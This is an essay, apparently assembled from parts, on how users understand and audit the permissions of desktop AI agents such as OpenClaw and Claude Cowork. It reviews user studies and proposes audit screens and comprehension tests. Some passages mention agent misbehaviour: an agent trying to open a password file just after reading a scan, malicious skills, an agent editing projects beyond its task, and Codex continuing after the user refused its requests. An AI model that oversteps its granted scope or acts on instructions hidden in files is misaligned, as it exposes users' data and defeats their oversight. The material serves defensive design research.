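Discarding a session also clears its journal, so a user who is alarmed by the attempt on the password file and discards everything erases the evidence. A product should keep the record separately, where the agent can't alter it.

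### What people misunderstood about OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that can run commands, manage files and use a browser on someone's computer. People extend it with skills, which are add-ons that can bring in instructions, code and other software. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, examined how well people understand what such an agent can do and what it leaves behind.

They first collected official documentation, security advisories, reports on malicious skills, news stories, tutorials and online discussions. They used this material to map the risks from installation to removal and to prepare interview questions. The paper doesn't give the size of the collection, so it can't show how common each problem is. It mentions that people have begun selling installation and removal services for OpenClaw.

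Peng and Li then interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38, from non-technical users to experts who had deployed agents. Several had used OpenClaw or something similar, while others knew of it from tutorials, news or friends.

- **Skills:** Twelve people recognised that skills could be risky but lacked a concrete idea of what one could do. One wasn't sure whether a skill ran code or only gave the agent instructions.
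- **Persistence:** People thought of documents and access keys, but often overlooked changed settings, scheduled tasks and programs left running in the background. Some had assumed that the agent would stop and ask much more often than it might.
- **Removal:** People doubted that they could tell whether uninstalling the app had removed everything. This doubt was reasonable, because added software, altered settings and stored credentials can all remain after the app has gone.

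Participants wanted to check an agent's work afterwards as well as receive warnings beforehand. The interviewers had shown them sketches of audit screens, which probably encouraged that answer. Participants' comments on what the screens should contain are more informative; one person wanted "a summary of what is still there now, not just a log".

### Testing an audit screen

Peng and Li built AgentTrace, a mock-up with five views: a timeline, a map of the files and other resources the agent touched, a permission history, the trigger for each action, and a list of lasting changes.

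Twelve people who hadn't taken part in the interviews tested AgentTrace. Each inspected three prepared sessions, both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simplified log. In one session, the agent completed its task but left a program running in the background.

| Average result | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
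| Clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With the summary and log, people often understood that the task had succeeded but missed its side effects. Their clean-up plans were vague, such as "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named the specific settings, programs or scheduled tasks they would check.

The gains are large, but the test had only 12 participants and favoured AgentTrace, since several of its views matched the questions people had to answer. The comparison log was also simplified, so the test can't separate the benefit of a better layout from that of more information. The paper's significance figures look too strong for such a small sample, although the performance gains are large enough to remain significant after a correction.

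The researchers also asked people to look at the record, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would open AgentTrace after a task that appeared to succeed. A working product would first have to capture all those events.

### Permissions that outlast the task

The things an agent leaves behind can include permissions. Michael and Roesner checked for this in their walkthroughs of commercial agents in May and June 2026. They granted a permission, tried to revoke it, and then repeated the task to see whether it failed.

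Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder from within the Claude Cowork app. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the history and kept theirs. The warning in Cowork's request for permission to delete files wrongly suggested that starting a new task would end that permission. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were uninstalling the app or using the operating system's own controls, if it had suitable ones.

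This could easily surprise the household user. If they reopened the tidy-up session months later to ask about a file name, the agent would again be able to delete papers in Scans, including any they had added since.

Cowork has changed considerably since then. On 23 June, Anthropic (2026) began letting users delete sessions from the sidebar and other lists. For most individual users, new tasks now run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says these tasks can reach the connected folders only while the desktop app is open. Claude can also open, change or delete files outside those folders if the user lets it operate other apps on the screen.

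Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that a deleted task disappears from the history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days. Deleting the task should also prevent anyone from reopening it with its old permissions, though the guide doesn't guarantee this.

None of Anthropic's Cowork guides from late November explains how to disconnect a folder from a session the user wants to keep. The app may have a control that the guides omit, so someone would need to repeat the walkthrough to find out whether the problem remains. Users may also have trouble finding the right session. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says they can search past cloud sessions only by title, which won't help them find every session with access to Scans.

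Administrators have more control in a version of the desktop app for organisations that get the model through another provider. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes a setting that limits which folders users can attach, or prevents them from attaching any. The system checks each folder's real location, so users can't get around the limit with a link.

Other products also keep permissions from one session to the next. In the desktop version of Claude Code, "Always allow" tool permissions have survived restarts since May 2026, and the app now shows their scope. The app also remembers the permission mode a user picks for each folder. A new session can start in a different mode if the user's or organisation's settings specify one, so Anthropic advises checking the mode before sending the first message. This saves users from repeating their choices, but a decision they made for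 one job may also apply to the next.

YoloFS saves its rules for future sessions, but the user can change a rule at any time, and the change applies from the next access. Of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

### What "End access" should do

The user thinks about who can open Scans, while Cowork attaches folders to sessions. A permission surface should therefore have a page for each folder that lists every session, rule and scheduled task that can reach it. An "End access" button on that page should:

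1. Stop any command that is using the folder.
2. Remove the folder from all sessions, including old ones.
3. Remove or narrow the standing rules that allow access to it.
4. Pause scheduled tasks that depend on it.
5. Try to open a harmless test file in the folder with the agent's permissions, and show the user whether the system blocks it.

Ending access prevents future reads but doesn't retrieve anything the agent has already sent to the provider. In Cowork, information from a cloud task can also carry over into later chats through Claude's memory, unless the user turned memory off before the first message. An agent that can no longer open Scans might still have the landlord's name in memory. The surface should let the user delete the session's history and any memories from it separately.

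With Cowork as Anthropic documented it in late November, the household user could take these steps:

1. Stop the task, and pause or delete any scheduled task that uses Scans.
2. Save anything worth keeping from the session.
3. Delete the task from the "⋮" menu, along with any other task that has access to Scans.
4. Quit the desktop app if no other task needs it. Cloud sessions can't reach the computer while the app is closed.
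5. Check the operating system's privacy settings, and remove the app's access to the folder if they list it.

Quitting the app cuts its connection to the computer only until the user opens it again. The third step, deleting the task, has a worse drawback because it also deletes the task's history, so the user has to lose the record to be reasonably sure of ending the access. Someone who connected only a duplicate of Scans could instead copy the results out and delete the duplicate.

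### A record people can read in under a minute

A complete log of the tidy-up would contain 240 reads, 212 renames and 17 deletions, a total of 469 entries, plus any unusual events. If the entries were listed chronologically, an attempt to open the password file could easily be entry 300. An investigator would need the full log, but most people have little reason to read hundreds of routine entries when the papers appear to be in order.

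The first screen should begin with anything the user may need to act on, then show which permissions are still active:

> **Scans tidy-up: finished at 14:32**
>
> **Check this:** The agent tried to open `passwords.txt` just after reading `scan_0142.pdf`. Your computer blocked it. [Show scan]
>
> **Still allowed:** The agent can read and change files in Scans. [End access]
>
> **Changed:** 212 files renamed, 17 deleted, none overwritten. You can undo this for 30 days. [Show files]
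>
> **You refused:** Deleting `scan_0088.pdf`
>
> **Sent to the AI provider:** 240 file names, the contents of 226 scans, and 1 email you allowed
>
> [Full log] [Agent's summary]

Most people could read this in about half a minute. The provider received the contents of only 226 scans because a local program used checksums to identify the other 14 as exact copies. The agent's summary is available, but the numbers on the screen come from the harness and the file system.

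The wording "just after reading" points the user to a possible cause without claiming that the scan caused the attempt. Some of Peng and Li's participants found the view of triggers hard to follow, especially when it had to distinguish the user's wishes from the agent's own planning. The order of events is easier to understand, and the system can record it reliably.

Only some blocked access attempts belong under "Check this". Ordinary programs often look for settings files outside their working folder, and people shown a list of 30 harmless refusals would learn to skip that part of the screen. The product could group those refusals in the full log and reserve "Check this" for attempts to reach passwords, email, personal documents or the agent's own permissions.

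The screen should also distinguish "none" from "not recorded". A product that logs only tool calls has no record of the files a script opens, so after the agent runs one, the screen should show "The agent ran 1 script. This app can't list the files the script opened" rather than "No other files opened".

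## Checking whether users understand the boundary

A screen can describe an agent's access accurately and still leave people with the wrong idea of it. To find out, a designer could ask the household user whether the screen was clear, ask which files the agent can open, watch how they answer a request, or check the papers afterwards. Each of these measures something different:

| What the study measures | In the household tidy-up | How a good result can mislead |
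|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | The user says they understand what the agent may do | They may be confident and wrong |
| Correct answers | The user knows that the agent can't open the password file | They may know the limit and still approve a request to go past it |
| Decisions | The user refuses a request that has nothing to do with the task | They may refuse everything |
| Harm prevented | The contract is still there and the passwords never left the computer | A sandbox may have saved them, or nothing may have gone wrong that day |

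Research on agents has mostly measured what users decide and how well they think they understand those decisions. Yan, for example, had participants rate how clearly they understood what each decision allowed, but didn't test whether they were right. Anthropic reports how many of its 1,053 testers refused a dangerous command, but not what the others thought the command would do.

Anthropic also tried to measure harm in real sessions. A model graded each flagged session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Measuring harm comes closer to testing what a product is for, but it can't show whether users in the safer sessions understood anything about their permissions.

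### What practitioners say about themselves

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Only 107 answered the questions about permissions, because the survey skipped them for anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

| Survey answer | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Fully understand how agents behave | 73.0% | 115 |
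| Have doubted what an agent claimed to be doing | 62.6% | 115 |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% | 107 |
| Skim them | 33.6% | 107 |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% | 107 |
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% | 107 |
| Less willing to let an agent delete files | 69.2% | 107 |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% | 107 |
| Want persistent records or audit logs | 57.9% | 107 |

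The top two rows represent about 84 and 72 people, so at least 41 of the 115 must have claimed full understanding and also doubted what an agent told them. Those answers can be consistent, since someone who understands agents well knows that they sometimes misreport their work. But many of these people probably meant something fairly modest by "full understanding". Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves to a researcher, described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and other things they could observe.

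Salerno and colleagues warn that the survey and the interviews aren't directly comparable, and that people usually rate their own understanding higher than they would score on a test. The answers also seem to depend on how the question is worded. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

The answers about reading are more worrying for a permission surface. Almost everyone was more comfortable with read-only access, yet most would never let an agent see sensitive data. At least 64 of the 107 respondents must have given both answers. A person can keep to both only by knowing which sensitive files the agent can reach, but just 26.2% said they watched which files it read. Someone might grant read-only access to Documents because it sounds safe, forgetting that the folder holds a password file, and so expose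 data they never wanted an agent to see.

Two of the interviewees had misjudged a boundary. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change a single project, but the agent changed others as well. The permission allowed this, but the interviewee had expected the agent to stay within the task. Another refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. It may have found an acceptable alternative, as Salerno and colleagues point out, but nothing on the screen showed whether it had.

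All of this is self-report from volunteers who work in software. It is good evidence of what practitioners believe about their own habits and want from a product, but it can't show how many of them could correctly list what their agent could open.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also careful about permissions, even though programmers have a strong habit of checking other people's work.

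Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the 97 who reviewed code less carefully, 65 (67%) did the same. The difference could be due to chance.

The survey asked developers about seven types of action. The share who often approved an action without a close look was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, though still 21%, and highest for access to the internet, external services or connected tools, at 36%. The survey's closest category to deleting files was "destructive or privileged commands", which fell between those two figures.

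A rate of one in five for secrets is high, given that a single approval can disclose a password. This also helps explain the difference between code and actions. A developer can still find a bad line of code when reviewing the work, but reading a credentials file doesn't change any code, so even a perfect code review would miss it.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to let through four types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but cautious people may also be more likely to inspect diffs. The researchers propose testing whether a preview of an action's effects improves decisions as well as confidence, which would be a useful experiment.

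Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who follow the news about agents also trust their own ability to step in; awareness itself probably doesn't make them careless. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a general warning about AI mistakes will make users read the next request.

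The survey's 61% figure also relies on developers' reports of their own behaviour. It describes a habit, and some of those approvals will have been correct, since approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be sensible. The survey didn't cover which actions people had already allowed through standing rules.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Usage data avoids the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's behaviour in Claude Code changed with experience, before auto mode became the default:

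| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

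User interruptions don't have much to do with permissions. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping the agent from opening or deleting a file.

The experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The data covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

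By the summer of 2026, skipping permission prompts had spread well beyond the heaviest users. Anthropic later reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. It describes four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing the result. Participants rarely did the monitoring. Most of them gave the agent small tasks that finished quickly, so there may have been little to monitor. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, a year and a half ago, and agents have developed quickly, so the findings may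 be out of date.

The shortcuts participants took matter more for permissions. Several assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. One looked only at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. That participant would notice a badly renamed scan but couldn't find out that the agent had also opened the password file.

Setting limits beforehand would protect that person, but participants differed a lot in how much they did this. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode and had barely changed the configuration. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that participants tended to trust the agent when working with something unfamiliar. A household user who has never seen a shell command is in that position most of the time.

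### The missing study

No published study appears to have tested whether people know which files on their own computer an agent can read, change or delete, although several come close. Designers therefore lack direct evidence about what developers or other users understand.

*OAuthHub* (2026) tested whether people understood permissions for online accounts, such as letting Zoom or Uber use their data from another service. Between 91% and 97% of participants, depending on the app, understood that the ordinary permission gave full access to their data. With a narrower permission, between 87% and 97% correctly identified what the app would receive. Identifying the overall scope of one permission is fairly easy, though. The 2012 Android survey asked about details, and 8 of 302 people answered all three questions correctly. How well people seem to understand a permission depends heavily on what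 the researcher asks.

Two other studies concern AI tools but not file permissions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found signs in chat logs that people weren't sure whether an assistant could reach their own machine, run code or remember earlier sessions. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial ones to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000. The participants mostly managed the tasks, though they often misjudged what the agents could do. They used chatbots frequently, so people with less experience might have struggled more.

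*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) shows why the missing study matters. In an experiment with 54 people who built a variant of tic-tac-toe, novices with a coding agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but did worse on questions about how it worked. A household user could likewise finish the tidy-up with 240 well-named papers without knowing what else the agent could open.

### Eight questions about one folder

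A designer can run a basic version of this study in a week or two. It needs the permission surface, a test computer full of invented documents, and about 60 people who resemble the intended users. For the household product, that means people who don't write software. Suppose the surface shows this:

> **Scans tidy-up**
>
> The agent can open the 240 files in Scans, and any you add while it is working. What it opens goes to the AI provider's servers.
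>
> It can prepare new names and deletions. Your files stay as they are until you accept the changes.
>
> It has to ask you before it opens an email. Your computer blocks it from opening or changing anything else.
>
> Closed to the agent: Scans/Medical (6 files)

Each participant reads it, then answers eight questions of the form "During this task, can the agent do this?" The choices are "Yes, without asking me", "Only if I agree", "No" and "I don't know".

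| Can the agent... | Correct answer | What a mistake could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open a gas bill in Scans? | Yes | The user thinks it works from file names alone |
| 2. Open a bank letter you save in Scans while it is working? | Yes | The user thinks they shared only the files that were there at the start |
| 3. Send the text of a bill to the AI provider? | Yes | The user thinks reading happens only on their computer |
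| 4. Open an email from your landlord? | Only if I agree | The user has missed the exception for email |
| 5. Delete your signed contract from Scans? | Only if I agree | The user thinks the contract is safe whatever they accept |
| 6. Open a hospital letter in Scans/Medical? | No | The user thinks access to a folder always includes its subfolders |
| 7. Open a file of passwords in Documents? | No | The user thinks the agent can open whatever they can |
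| 8. Run a script that deletes a photo in Pictures? | No | The user thinks a script can get round the limit |

Questions about specific files work better than questions such as "Does the agent have write access?", which test vocabulary. The wording should also make clear that the questions are about what the system allows. Otherwise some people will answer "No" to question 5 because they can't imagine why an agent would delete a contract.

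To find the correct answers, somebody should make the agent attempt all eight actions on the test computer, then record what happens. The designer shouldn't rely on the product's documentation, which is sometimes out of date or contradicts itself. If the script in question 8 does delete the photo, fixing that is more urgent than improving the product's wording.

The surface should stay visible during the questions, as it would during a real task, and the order of the questions should vary. Asking how sure people are of each answer also helps, because someone who is unsure whether the agent can read a new bank letter may check before saving it, while someone who is sure the agent can't has no reason to check.

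If the test runs online, the designer has to check that participants are real and paying attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues received 583 submissions to their survey and kept 203. Many of the excluded respondents had finished implausibly fast, and five had identified themselves as bots or language models.

### Planting a request

The eight questions test only knowledge, so the designer also needs to observe behaviour. A second group of 60 people should supervise a tidy-up without answering the questions first, because questions about passwords and email would make them more cautious.

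During the session, the agent asks to open the landlord's email to date a letter. Later it asks to open an email from the user's bank with the subject "Your new security code", giving the reason "to confirm the account holder". Renaming scans doesn't require a security code. The bank email request should look exactly like the product's other requests and appear after as many of them as a user would normally have seen by then.

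Including the landlord's email makes the result easier to interpret. Someone who allows the landlord's request and refuses the bank's has told the two apart, but someone who refuses both may refuse every request. Each session should contain only one planted request, or people will start looking for the next.

In Anthropic's experiment, approving the dangerous command never ran it. The household test can handle the bank's email in the same way, and the researcher should explain the deception afterwards. Participants will still know that the documents aren't theirs, so they may be more careless than they would be at home.

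The deletions can be real, since they affect only invented papers on a test computer. At the end of the session, the researcher checks whether the contract is still there. If it is, the notes should record whether the participant chose to keep it or deleted it and had to recover it. The product protected the contract in both cases, but the participant recognised it only in the first.

The second group can then answer the eight questions and explain why they allowed or refused each email. Their answers will help the designer decide what to fix. The session will have taught these people some of the boundary, so their answers are best counted separately from the first group's.

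### What 24 wrong answers would mean

Suppose that in the first group, 24 of the 60 people get question 2 wrong. They don't realise that the agent can open a bank letter they save in Scans while it is working. That is 40%, but another 60 people would give a somewhat different figure. The usual formula for the uncertainty takes the share who were wrong, the share who were right and the number of people:

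√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.063

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 52%. The calculation assumes that the 60 people are a random sample of the product's users, but volunteers are never quite a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The result is still clear enough to act on. Even at the most favourable end of the interval, more than a quarter of users would be wrong about who can read their next bank letter. Testing more people would narrow the interval but not change the decision.

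The wrong answers also suggest what to fix. If most of the 24 chose "No", they probably missed the words "and any you add while it is working", which are easy to skip at the end of a sentence. The designer could put that fact on its own line, or show a notice when someone saves a file in the folder. If most chose "Only if I agree", they may have assumed that the rule about email applied to anything new.

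Suppose the designer makes the change and tests it on 60 new people, and 9 of them (15%) get the question wrong. The error rate is 25 percentage points lower than before, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 40, so the new version is almost certainly better, though it may still not be good enough.

### Setting the pass mark

The designer should choose the pass mark before seeing any results, because it is tempting to excuse a poor result, such as 15%, afterwards. This kind of test has no established standard, so any pass mark is a judgement.

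Mistakes in one direction are more dangerous. A user who thinks the agent can do less than it really can may leave a sensitive file within its reach. A user who thinks it can do more may worry unnecessarily or give up on the product, which is a real cost but doesn't expose anything. A reasonable pass mark for each question with 60 people would be:

- **At most one person** believes the agent has less access than it does. The true share is then probably below 10%, since the 95% interval for 1 in 60 ends at about 9%.
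- **At most five people** give any wrong answer, including "I don't know". The interval for 5 in 60 ends at about 18%.

These intervals use the exact Clopper-Pearson method because the simpler formula is unreliable when so few people are wrong. The revised surface would fail, with 9 wrong answers where the limit is 5.

The stricter limit is hard to meet with a small group. A surface that misled only 2% of users on a question would fail about a third of the time, because by chance at least two of the 60 people tested would be misled. With 200 people, the designer could accept up to 11 mistakes on a question and still be fairly confident that the surface misled fewer than 10% of all users. A team that can afford a larger test should run one before rejecting a surface that narrowly failed.

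The limit for the planted request could be five approvals out of 60. Few current products are likely to meet it, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The next step should depend on the reasons people give. If they thought the bank's email was part of the job, the request needs to show more clearly what the agent wants to open. If they knew it wasn't and clicked "Allow" anyway, better wording probably won't help much, and the product should block the agent from opening that kind of email during a tidy-up.
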